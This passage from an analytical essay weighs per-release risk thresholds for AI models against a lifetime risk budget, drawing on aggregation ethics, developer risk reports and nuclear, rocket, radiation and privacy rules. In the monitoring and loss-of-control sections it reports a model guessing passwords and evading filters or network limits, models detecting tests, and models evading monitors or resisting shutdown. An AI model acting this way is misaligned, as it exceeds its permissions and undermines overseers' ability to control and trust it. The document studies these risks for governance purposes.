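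A constant risk would eventually exhaust any budget, so Ord wants the risk to keep falling. If it starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90.46%. The post adds that the risk need not fall forever if it is small enough and the future has an end. For example, a constant yearly risk of 1 in 100 trillion would add up to about 1% over the trillion years that might remain before some insurmountable limit.

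Ord's argument gives anyone who values the distant future a strong reason to care about total risk, but it does not show that past risk should count. His budget covers only future risk, so the risk from each century humanity survives no longer counts against it. For example, he does not subtract the risk humanity faced during the Cold War from the risk later generations may take.

His example does show what goes wrong if people keep restarting the schedule. Suppose humanity follows the falling schedule for ten centuries and survives. If it continues, the remaining risk is about 3.4%. If people decide that past risk is irrelevant and restart at 1%, the remaining risk is 9.5%, the same as at the start. If they restart every ten centuries, each block of ten carries a 6.3% risk, and the total risk approaches 100%.

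Someone who considers only future risk can also object to restarting the budget if they expect others to follow the example. A regulator who ignores the budget once makes it easier for the next regulator to ignore it, so the risk of an extra release includes the risk from later releases that it encourages. This argument depends on how people respond to precedent, and it would have little force if everyone knew that a release was the developer's last.

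### What the people exposed can claim

These arguments largely leave out the people who bear the risk. Philosophers who study how to weigh harms to different people have looked at repeated risk from their side. Many people think it is wrong to cure any number of headaches if one person would die as a result, but fine to cure one headache at a tiny risk to someone's life, as people do when they drive to buy aspirin for a friend. Dougherty (2013) argues in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that these judgements are inconsistent, because someone who keeps taking the tiny risk will probably cause a death.

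Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) uses the conflict to argue against any moral view that lets large numbers of people outweigh one person for some harms but not for others. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* restates Horton's central case. A person walks down a corridor with a zillion rooms on each side. A button at each pair of rooms cures the headache of the person on the left and gives the person on the right a ticket in a zillion-ticket lottery whose winner will die. Pressing any one button seems as acceptable as driving to buy aspirin, but pressing all of them cures a zillion headaches and kills someone for certain.

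Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* asks a similar question, whether people may keep taking small risks when some of those risks are sure to end in harm. The corridor shows that one must give up either the claim that permission for each act adds up to permission for the series or a common view about headaches and lives. It does not show which to give up. Horton would give up the view about headaches and lives.

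The corridor also differs from AI releases in how the risk is spread. Everyone on the right of the corridor holds at most one ticket, so no one ever faces more than a one-in-a-zillion chance of death, however many buttons are pressed. With AI releases, the same people hold a ticket in every draw, and they all lose together. After twenty releases at 1%, each person has run an 18.2% risk and can complain about that total, which no one in the corridor can do.

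This complaint may still hold after the risk has passed, but that does not show that the risk should count against the next release. Suppose someone points a revolver at a sleeping stranger, with one of its hundred chambers loaded, and pulls the trigger. He acts wrongly even if the chamber is empty. If he spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger again, the second act is wrong for the same reason, but this does not show that the first pull makes the second worse. Someone who considers only the risk ahead at each pull can condemn both without adding the risks together.

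Anyone who counts past risk against the next release must believe that there is a limit to the risk others may impose on a person without consent, and that risk already imposed uses up part of it. Other burdens sometimes work like this. A nurse who has covered the last four night shifts has a stronger claim to be excused from the next than an equally rested colleague who has covered none. But the nurse's claim is partly a comparison with a colleague who could take the shift, and nobody can take over another person's share of a global catastrophe.

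The better comparison is between those who bear the risk and those who profit from it. An AI company's owners gain from each release, while most of the people the release endangers own no part of the company and had no say in the decision. People who have been exposed to a 4% risk and received little in return can reasonably ask why they should accept more. Their complaint is also a reason to share the benefits of AI more widely, which would address it without limiting total risk.

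Public consent would settle whether past risk should count against the next release. If people had agreed to a total risk of 5%, their consent would not cover a release that took the total above 5%, however beneficial it was. If they had agreed to each release separately, knowing the risk already taken, they would have no complaint about the total. The public has not agreed to either, so a regulator who sets a limit on its behalf has to guess which of these people would want to be asked. Many would probably want to know the total before agreeing to the first release.

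If a budget is based on people's claims, how much of it has been used would depend on when each person was born. Someone born after A's earlier releases was never exposed to the 4% risk and has a claim only about the risk from then on. This makes little difference if AI development lasts ten years, but if it lasts fifty, much of the population will be new, and the budget might have to be partly renewed for them even though the older generation has reached its limit.

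Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that it is sometimes better to prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people than to prevent the same harm from certainly happening to a few. This gives a whole population a serious claim against even a small chance of catastrophe, but the claim applies to each release whether or not anyone adds up the risks of earlier ones.

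### Responsibility, early starters and benefits

One practical argument for judging each release separately is that it makes responsibility clear. Specific people approve a model on the evidence they have, and others can later hold them to account. Under a lifetime budget, a new chief executive might have to withhold a safe-looking model because a predecessor approved several risky ones. But organisations routinely live with their predecessors' decisions, such as loans that new management has to repay. If each executive answers only for one release, nobody answers for the cumulative risk of 18.2%. A company can keep a named person responsible for each release and make another responsible for the total risk.

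Another argument is that a budget penalises developers for starting early. A and B have identical models, but only A has to stop. A may also have learned more about safety from its earlier releases, so the rule could leave the market to a less experienced company. It would also give A's staff a reason to leave, found a new company and begin with a full budget.

This is a good objection to giving every developer its own budget of the same size. An industry-wide budget avoids it, because A's and B's models then count against the same total. With 4% already used, only about 1% would remain, and neither company could release a model with a 1.5% risk. B could still complain that risks A took limit what B can release. But A earned income and a technical lead by exposing the public to those risks, so it is not obvious that ignoring them would be fairer. A regulator worried about punishing companies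 for decisions made before any budget existed could start counting from the day the rule takes effect.

The last argument is about benefits. A model that could end most infectious disease might be worth a 1.5% risk, but a 5% lifetime budget would block it if its developer had already used 4% on slightly better chatbots. It seems better to weigh each model's benefits against its risk when it arrives.

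This argument supports weighing each case on its merits, but not a per-release threshold. A 1% threshold would also block the medical model, and it would have allowed the chatbots whatever their purpose. A budget at least gives its holder a reason not to approve the chatbots, since each one uses up some of the budget that a better model might need. A price on risk would make that comparison explicit.

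An unexpectedly valuable model may appear after the risk budget has run out. Never raising the cap would sometimes mean rejecting a release that everyone has reason to want, but raising it for every attractive model would defeat its purpose. A reasonable middle course is to raise it only in response to information that would have led the regulator to set a higher cap at the outset, such as evidence that AI can cure far more diseases than anyone expected. An exhausted budget would not by itself justify raising the cap.

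### Judging acts or judging policies

Wu gives the clearest account of what divides the two sides, with an example that involves no risk. Each day, someone can save people on only one of two islands. The choice is between two lives and forty arms on Monday, eighty arms and 1,600 fingers on Tuesday, and 3,200 fingers and one life on Wednesday. Many people find it plausible that twenty arms outweigh a life and twenty fingers outweigh an arm, but that no number of fingers outweighs a life. A person who follows this view each day will save forty arms, 1,600 fingers and one life. Choosing the other island every day would have saved twice as many of each.

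Wu distinguishes two ways of making such choices. From the Immediate Perspective, a person compares the effects of the options available now, including their effects on later options. From the Planning Perspective, a person considers every outcome that a series of choices could produce and picks a series that leads to one of the best. The objection to counting past risk belongs to the Immediate Perspective, and the lifetime budget belongs to the Planning Perspective.

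Horton objects to both perspectives, and his objections carry over to AI. If each release is judged alone, a regulator might approve twenty releases one at a time that it would refuse as a single package with an 18.2% risk, which would be strange. But it also seems strange that the right decision on a developer's first model should depend on whether the company will go bankrupt before it builds a second, as it could if the whole plan is judged. Wu observes that each objection persuades only someone who already accepts the opposite perspective, so neither can settle the dispute.

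In most ordinary cases, the choice of perspective makes no difference. Wu holds that both perspectives permit the same courses of action if a person has finitely many choices to make and consistent preferences, meaning that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A regulator who judged every release only by its expected consequences, with sound estimates and a fixed end point, would therefore make the same decisions with or without a plan. In the earlier example, such a regulator would stop after nine releases either way.

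A lifetime budget can lead to different decisions if the regulator expects later estimates to be biased, if it expects its successors to give in to pressure, or if the people exposed have a claim about their total risk that surviving does not cancel. Wu suggests that planning may be the right perspective when a series of choices affects the same person repeatedly, and that judging each choice alone may be right when each affects different people. If so, the planning perspective would apply to AI catastrophe, because every release endangers largely the same population. But Wu offers this only as a possibility, and someone who thinks a risk no longer matters once people have survived it will still see no reason to treat A's model differently from B's.

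## Whether the risks of successive models can be estimated and added up

To apply a per-release threshold, assessors only have to judge whether a model's risk is above or below it. If they are confident that the risk of catastrophe is between 0.001% and 0.05%, they can pass the model under a 0.1% threshold without narrowing the range. A lifetime budget requires estimates that can be added together. After a hundred releases in the same range, the total could be anywhere from 0.1% to 4.9%, and assessors would not know whether the developer had used almost none of a 5% budget or almost all of it.

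Developers do not publish such numbers at present. They publish test results, statements that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, and ratings in words.

### Ratings in words

Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models in similar words since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it very low but "not fully negligible". It later used almost the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6. But the rating changed between the system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026).

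| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the card | 24 July 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Rating | Very low, but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview | Low |
| What the rating covers | Significantly harmful outcomes that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models substantially enable | Catastrophic harm from misalignment |
| Main reason | No more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and no more worrying in its behaviour | The assessment in the August Risk Report |

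The newer model has the worse rating, although it got the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic had already changed the rating in August because, as it explained in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The models it had previously rated "very low" had not changed, so anyone keeping a running total would have had to go back and raise the old entries.

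Neither "low" nor "very low" has a published range, so nobody could say how much the risk differs between them. "Low" could mean twice as much risk as "very low" or fifty times as much. The risk can also rise while the rating stays the same. In June, Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5 as very low risk "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

Adding the two ratings would not give a total, even if they were expressed as numbers, because each describes the company's models as a group and the older models would be counted twice. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August assessment also covered an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. A budget requires estimates of the risk each model adds, or of the risk the whole group poses in each period, and the ratings provide neither.

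Verbal risk ratings cannot be combined within a single card either. For Opus 5, Anthropic called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible" and the risk from misalignment "very low", but gave no figure for the two together. Ziosi and colleagues identified this gap in methods and left it to developers, regulators, standards bodies and researchers to fill. A budget holder would need a combined figure for each model before adding up the series.

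Anthropic reached its verdict on Opus 5 largely by comparing it with earlier models. Such comparisons can support an estimate of total risk if the first model has a numerical risk estimate and each later model is no riskier, but the total is unreliable if any of the comparisons are. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that some reassuring verdicts on that model rest on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

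The August Risk Report contains a much longer argument about misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes it as more formal than Anthropic's treatment of automated research or of chemical and biological weapons. But its main claims are still expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic calls severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely" and considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate the resulting catastrophic harm.

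A reader might take "very unlikely" to mean anything from 0.1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" to mean that 30% to 50% of such harm would not be prevented. If a misaligned model would always attempt a catastrophe, each model would have a 0.03% to 2.5% chance of causing one this way. For ten separate models with the same ratings, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 0.3% to 22%.

### From a scenario to a number

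Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to replace such words with numbers. They work at SaferAI, like most of the team behind the risk tolerance framework of Campos and colleagues. They calculate risk by multiplying how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. An invented example about biological attacks can illustrate the method's six steps.

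1. Analysts choose scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and method of attack, and pick a set that represents the whole. One scenario might be a small terrorist group that tries to cause a pandemic.
2. They break each scenario into factors: the number of groups, the attempts each group makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. They estimate the baseline, which is the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. Suppose five groups each make one attempt every five years, or one attempt a year in all. If an attempt has four stages with success rates of 20%, 5%, 20% and 50%, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and the baseline risk is 0.1% a year.
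4. They choose indicators of what a model can do, such as its scores on benchmarks.
5. Experts estimate how a model with given scores would change each factor. This change is the uplift from AI. If the model raised the success rate at the second stage from 5% to 15%, the yearly risk would rise to 0.3%, an uplift of 0.2 percentage points.
6. A computer combines the estimates. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for every factor, and the program draws values from those ranges many times over and multiplies them. The result is a spread of possible risks, from which analysts can read off, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds a certain sum.

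For the fifth step, Murray and colleagues use a structured procedure in which experts make estimates, discuss and revise them, and pool the results. Few people know both AI and a particular field of risk well, so the team also tried language models as estimators after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

Numbers of this kind suit a budget. For a catastrophe, whose severity is already fixed, the first two terms of the product give the expected number of catastrophes per year. This hazard rate can be added up across scenarios and years.

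The misuse risks of successive models can't simply be added together. If one model adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of misuse and its successor adds 0.3, attackers who can use either will mostly use the one that helps them more, so the two together add closer to 0.3 points than 0.5. For misuse, a budget holder should therefore add up the increase in risk for each year rather than for each model, and measure every year's increase from the same baseline without AI.

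The total also excludes the risk from any scenario that analysts have not modelled, which makes every estimate too low until someone identifies the missing scenario. Murray and colleagues accept that analysts cannot model everything, and ask only that the chosen scenarios cover enough of the risk to support a decision. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

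### How anyone could test the estimates

Murray and colleagues developed the method mainly on cyberattacks, where AI is already raising the risk and the harm can be measured in dollars, and report the detailed results in a companion paper. They argue that numerical predictions are easier to correct than verbal ones. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, analysts know the model is flawed, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute. They acknowledge that their risk models are difficult to check against events because there is little data so far on harm from AI.

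Comparing language models' estimates with those of human experts is a weaker test, because it can reveal an estimator whose answers differ from the others' but not an error they all share.

A short record without catastrophes gives only a loose upper bound on their risk. Twenty safe releases rule out, with 95% confidence, a constant risk above about 14% per release. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 safe releases. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks, but by the same arithmetic, ten years without an attack rule out only rates above about 0.3 attacks a year.

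### Loss of control

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, though they expect some fields to need adaptations. The third step is trivial for loss of control because a world without AI has no chance of losing control of AI, so the baseline is zero and the uplift is the entire risk. The experts therefore have to estimate the whole chain from scratch, rather than estimate how much a model would raise a known rate of attacks.

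An analyst could adapt the factors by counting copies of a model instead of terrorist groups, and opportunities to act against its developers instead of attempts. The stages might be evading the monitors, getting computing power outside the company and resisting shutdown. The hardest factor to estimate is how often a model would try to act against its developers.

Monitoring gives developers some evidence about these risks. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. An early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks, not pursuing a goal of its own, and did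 not regard occasional actions like these as a significant risk.

Turning such a rate into a probability of catastrophe is the hard part. Suppose a model produces 100 million responses and 0.01% of them, or 10,000, involve an attempt to get around a restriction. The risk would be about 1% if one attempt in a million led to a catastrophe, and 0.001% if one in a billion did. Nobody has data that would favour either figure, so an estimate for loss of control depends mostly on the estimator's judgement.

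### How errors behave in a sum

A total can be proportionally more accurate than the estimates that go into it. Suppose a developer makes twenty releases with a true risk of 0.2% each, and its estimates are typically wrong by 0.1 percentage points, or half the true risk, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The errors partly cancel when the estimates are added, so the total of about 4% is typically off by only 0.45 points, or about a ninth.

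Estimates of rare events tend to be wrong by a multiple, and such errors cancel poorly when the estimates are added. Suppose twenty models each have an estimated risk of 0.05%, but the true risk is ten times higher for half of them and ten times lower for the other half. The estimates add up to 1%, while the true total is about 5%, nearly all of it from the models whose risk was underestimated. A budget should therefore record the average of all the risks that the simulation produces, not the most likely value, which can be much lower.

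A bias shared by all the estimates does not cancel when they are added up. If twenty estimates of 0.05% were all ten times too low, the recorded total would be 1% and the true total would be 9.5%. A 5% budget would allow 102 such releases, by which time the true total would be 40%. A 0.1% per-release threshold would never stop the series, because each estimate would be below it.

Successive estimates from one company are likely to share mistakes, because the same people use the same tests and assume that the same safeguards work. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes such a case. For eleven months from May 2025, an internal setting switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, and stopped the system from logging alerts. The fault affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges.

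Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search those exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. Most came from the company's own staff or from tests of the models' limits. A manual review of the remaining 62 found no clearly worrying misuse. But any risk estimate from those eleven months that assumed the filters covered all traffic contained the same error, and adding the estimates would not have removed it. Anthropic concluded that other such faults were now more likely to exist, and raised its rating for chemical and biological risk.

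Alignment tests may also share a bias. Anthropic found that Opus 5 often recognised when it was being tested, though less often than some other recent models. If models behave better when they know they are being tested, every risk estimate based on such tests is too low. Anthropic thinks this probably did not undermine its conclusions about Opus 5, partly because it used real company code and past working sessions to make the tests realistic.

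### The incentive to report low numbers

Koessler and colleagues pointed out that a company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate its risk as low. This incentive affects both per-release thresholds and lifetime budgets, but in different ways. Under a threshold, it applies to the models that should not pass. If the threshold is 0.1%, a developer whose honest estimate is 0.15% can release the model by reporting 0.09%, while one whose honest estimate is 0.03% gains nothing by reporting 0.01%.

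A disadvantage of a lifetime risk budget is that any risk a developer leaves out of one model's estimate remains available for later models. Developers therefore have an incentive to underestimate the risk of every model, even the safest. Because the resulting errors all go in the same direction, they do not cancel out when the estimates are added.

A lifetime budget partly addresses underestimated risk, because whoever holds the budget keeps a record of past estimates. If an incident shows that a developer's estimates were three times too low, the holder can triple the old entries, and the developer loses the extra allowance it gained by underestimating. Under a per-release threshold, a correction changes the estimate for the next model but doesn't penalize the developer for the earlier ones. The budget's penalty works only if incidents reveal the underestimates before the budget runs out.

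Changing the formula will not remove a developer's motive to game it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that the problem lay in their culture as much as in their rules. thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, and adds that people determined to game a rule will always find a way. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to make or check the estimates.

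### Bounds, outside assessors and continuous monitoring

A regulator could require developers to record an upper bound on each model's risk instead of a best estimate. If a model's best estimate is 0.05% but experts think the risk could plausibly be as high as 0.5%, the developer would record 0.5%, and a 5% budget would last for ten such releases instead of about a hundred. The developer would usually stop releasing models too early, since the true risk is unlikely to be at its upper bound for every model. Learning more about its models could bring the upper bound closer to the best estimate, which gives the developer a commercial reason to pay for better risk research. But an upper bound covers only the errors that the experts considered, so experts who didn't know that a filter was off would have set theirs too low.

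A developer that cannot defend a single figure could report a range instead. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that rates the likelihood of harms on a scale with stated odds for each level. If twenty models each had a risk between 0.01% and 0.1%, their total risk would be between 0.2% and 2%. That range is too wide to enforce a 1% budget but narrow enough to enforce a 5% one, and it is much more useful than twenty ratings of "very low".

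Outside assessors can remove the motive to report low numbers, but they depend on what the company shows them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report and drew on some private material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who work from a company's own account can find gaps in its reasoning but will repeat its factual mistakes.

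Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misalignment. According to Clubic, the model had access to much of the company's internal messaging, confidential documents and source code, and finished in 24 minutes. Its review found the section broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed, but described one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported. The model had far more access than METR's staff had when they reviewed the same section, but it was also one of the models whose alignment was in question.

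*CENTRY* proposes to estimate risk continually while a system is in use, instead of relying on a single assessment at release. It defines risk as expected harm over a stated period. The framework predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings and measures how far events depart from the prediction. It uses the size and type of the discrepancy to infer whether the danger from the data, the hardware or the model has changed, then adjusts how the system uses that component. *CENTRY* treats the split into three components as a working approximation, since they may interact, and its proof that a system will stay within its risk budget holds only under stated assumptions.

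That budget covers only one system. To use it for a lifetime budget, someone would have to convert expected harm into a probability of catastrophe, record that probability every month for every system, and add up the monthly figures. Even then, a model that behaved as predicted until it caused a catastrophe would produce no surprise beforehand. A monitor that relied on Anthropic's alert logs would not have detected the missing filters either, because the same fault had switched off the logs.

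## How other fields limit both single acts and totals

Nuclear regulators, rocket ranges, space agencies and statistics offices all set limits on single acts, and most also keep some kind of total. The totals for reactors and rocket ranges are per year, so they are closer to a risk ceiling than to a lifetime budget. An astronaut's radiation record and a database's privacy budget cover a lifetime, but they count radiation and lost privacy rather than catastrophes.

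### Nuclear power: an allowance that depends on the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors and must approve many changes to their design or operation, such as testing certain valves less often. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) describes how a plant's owner can support a request for such a change with a risk calculation. Owners may use another method if they can justify it.

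The calculation starts with events that could begin an accident, such as a fire, flood or coolant leak. Analysts estimate how often each event happens and how likely the equipment and operators are to fail afterwards, then add up the results. The sum is the plant's core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. The NRC judges each change by how much it adds to this figure, and for larger additions it also looks at the plant's total.

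| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, normally without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A parallel set of limits, ten times stricter, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. A change must satisfy both sets.

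Suppose two plants request the same change, which would add 5 in a million to the risk at each. The first plant's total is 40 in a million and the second's is 120 in a million. The NRC would consider only the first request, although the change is equally dangerous at both plants. The same puzzle came up with developers A and B, who had identical models. The reason is easier to see here because the second plant's earlier changes are still in place and add to the danger every day the reactor runs.

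The total is a yearly rate, so it doesn't limit the risk over a plant's life. A reactor that stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year for 60 years would have a 0.6% chance of core damage, and a hundred such reactors would have a 45% chance that at least one suffered it. The NRC can accept this risk partly because a containment building and emergency plans can keep core damage from becoming a public disaster.

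The table also has a loophole like the one in staged AI releases. An owner whose plant is near the limit on total risk could split a change that adds 4 in a million into five that add 0.8 in a million each, and each would fall in the row where the total hardly matters. To guard against this, the NRC says owners should keep their risk model up to date with the current plant and submit the calculated effect of every change that they have sent for approval but not yet included in the model. An owner may also list earlier changes that made the plant safer.

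Combining several changes in one request can also hide risk, so the NRC wants the owner to give the contribution of each change that raises risk as well as the sum. An owner may not offset a higher risk from fairly common events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes.

Some changes are not included in this tally because owners can make them without NRC approval. Under a proposed NRC rule, owners could use quantitative risk results to show that such a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency. The total of these increases would then depend on how well owners update their risk models.

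When a plant uses up its total, the reactor keeps running, but the NRC considers only very small further increases in risk. If the total seems to be well above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to lower it. The owner can make room for new changes by making the plant safer. The NRC deliberately keeps the boundaries approximate. It calls its numbers indicative, reviews a request more closely as it approaches a boundary, and may accept one slightly over the boundary if the owner has a good argument.

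The NRC treats the numbers loosely because it doesn't fully trust them. Analysts handle uncertainty about failure rates by comparing the average of the plausible results with the limits. Uncertainty about what the model leaves out is harder to handle. One example is the influence of a plant's organisation and management, which the NRC says nobody can yet calculate. A request that meets the numerical limits must therefore also preserve several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the plant's owner must monitor the equipment afterwards to check that the assumptions hold.

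### Rocket launches: a firm limit per launch and a softer one per year

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. It limits the expected number of casualties among the public, which is the average number of people a launch would seriously injure or kill if it could be repeated many times. *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the FAA's separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000.

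The FAA also decided to state the new limit to one significant digit because it considered the calculations too uncertain for more. An estimate of 149 in a million therefore rounds down to 100 in a million (1 in 10,000) and meets the limit. The agency expected to save itself and the industry between $8.3 million and $16.7 million because launches with estimates between 90 and 149 in a million would no longer need individual waivers.

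The FAA was following the US Air Force, which had raised its own limit in 2010 after more than 5,000 launches under the old one. Even that many launches without a casualty are fairly weak evidence about the risk per launch. If all 5,000 had carried the full risk of 30 in a million allowed for one hazard, the expected number of casualties from that hazard would be 0.15. At three times that risk it would be 0.45, and if each accident hurt one person, the chance of seeing no casualties would still be 64%.

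The FAA made a similar point about its limit on individual risk, which allows no member of the public more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. The limit applies to each hazard or to the whole mission, depending on the type of vehicle. The company Orbital Sciences wanted the agency to set a more realistic figure based on the historical record. The FAA refused, partly because a one-in-a-million risk would probably produce no casualties in a few thousand launches, so a record without casualties doesn't justify relaxing the limit.

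Rocket regulators also have to decide what counts as one act. Since 2016 the FAA has set separate risk limits for an orbital launch and the later return to Earth, so a mission that includes both may carry up to twice the risk that one limit would allow. It kept one limit for suborbital flights, where the vehicle comes back down within minutes regardless of any later decision. ACTA, a launch-risk analysis company, pointed out that neither orbital limit covers a spacecraft that fails in orbit and later falls out of control. The FAA agreed, but replied that the law lets it license only deliberate returns.

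The FAA limits the risk of each flight but not the total risk across flights. Under the current regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, an operator may begin a flight only if all the risks to the public from that flight meet the criteria, regardless of how many flights came before. A thousand launches a year at the full limit would cause one casualty every ten years on average, and the rule would allow all of them.

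The military test ranges do have a yearly figure. In the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), safety staff from across the ranges agreed on these limits for expected casualties:

| Who is exposed | Per mission | Per year | Missions at the full limit that fit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30 |
| People essential to the mission, and staff working nearby | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 | 100 |

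The standard is advisory, and each range has to write it into its own rules. It uses "must" for strong requirements, which a range can depart from only with a waiver or an equally safe alternative, and "should" for goals, which a range meets as far as practical and can miss without a waiver. For the public, the mission limit is a "must" and the yearly limit is a "should" that applies only if the range measures yearly risk. For staff, both limits are a "must".

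A range commander keeps the records of risk assessments and waivers, and the range periodically reviews whether its activities fit the yearly criteria. Exceeding those criteria does not automatically stop launches. The commander may accept risk above any of the limits when the mission and the national need justify it, but must understand the extra risk and document the decision, preferably beforehand. The records then show both the overrun and who accepted it.

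The Range Commanders Council allows a range to use the yearly limit without a per-mission limit only for operations that are frequent and about a hundred times less risky than the per-mission limit allows. It also has separate criteria for catastrophic accidents, which a limit on expected casualties alone could allow.

Launch risk estimates are also very rough, and the Council acknowledges that their 90% confidence interval can span several orders of magnitude. It therefore lets a launch range skip the uncertainty analysis if the estimated risk is less than a third of the limit. Above a third, the range should work out how uncertain the estimate is before deciding whether to launch.

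### Radiation: an account for each person

Radiation workers have a yearly dose limit. Since a yearly limit does not cap the lifetime dose, NASA also sets a career limit for its astronauts, whose missions can expose them to far more radiation than most jobs on the ground.

A career limit makes sense because radiation protection generally assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to total dose. The harm can also be delayed. An astronaut may still develop cancer from a dose received ten years ago, whereas a launch that ended safely poses no further danger to people living near the site. Even someone who considers only future risk therefore has reason to look at the dose record.

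Each astronaut has their own dose record, and instruments measure the dose as it accumulates. An astronaut cannot fly a mission that would exceed the career limit, but can still train others or work on the ground. NASA sends another astronaut instead, who starts with a full allowance. The limit therefore protects each astronaut but does not cap the total radiation that the corps absorbs, so spaceflight can continue as long as there are new recruits.

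An AI developer has no such substitute, since a global catastrophe would fall on everyone.

### Data privacy: a total that follows from a theorem

A statistics office that publishes enough accurate tables about a town can reveal the answers of individual residents, because an attacker can work backwards from the tables. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each published figure. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. A method M of publishing results has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible results,

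Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 1.105, so an attacker learns very little about that person. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

The composition theorem shows what happens when an office publishes more than once. If k releases have privacy losses ε₁ to εₖ, the loss from all of them together is at most

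ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

When each release has its own independent noise, the probability of two particular results is the product of their separate probabilities. One person's record changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^(ε₁) and the second by at most e^(ε₂), so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The theorem still holds if someone chooses the second question after seeing the answer to the first.

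Privacy losses therefore add up just as hazards do. Twenty releases at 0.1 each give a total loss of 2, or a factor of 7.4, and a hundred give 10, or a factor of 22,000. The simple sum is often too pessimistic. A stronger version of the theorem lowers the total for the hundred releases to about 6.3, a factor of about 550, if the office accepts a roughly one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

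The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the published results of the 2020 census. It set a budget for total privacy loss and divided it among the tables and the levels of geography, from the whole country down to single blocks. Giving one table a larger share made that table more accurate and left less for the others. Only the Bureau holds the confidential answers, so nobody else can use up the budget. Once the Bureau has used all of it, it must raise the budget to publish anything more from those answers. Outside pressure can influence that decision, as in 2021, when the Bureau increased its budget after data users complained that its trial files were too inaccurate.

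When Apple began to collect statistics on how people use its devices, such as which emoji they type, its software added noise on the device before sending anything and limited the privacy loss each day. Researchers who examined the system in 2017 criticised it for renewing this allowance every day without limiting the total. If the daily allowance were 1, for example, ten days of data that reflect the same habit could carry a total loss of 10, the same as the hundred small releases above, and the bound would keep growing for as long as the person used the device.

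Apple's system stayed within a limit each day but gave no lasting guarantee. Of the four fields, this is the closest parallel to a per-release threshold without a budget. It also shows that a total may be missing even when it would be easy to calculate, since a simple counter could have added up the daily losses.

| Field | Limit on a single act or period | Limit on the total | Who keeps the account | When the total is used up |
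|---|---|---|---|---|
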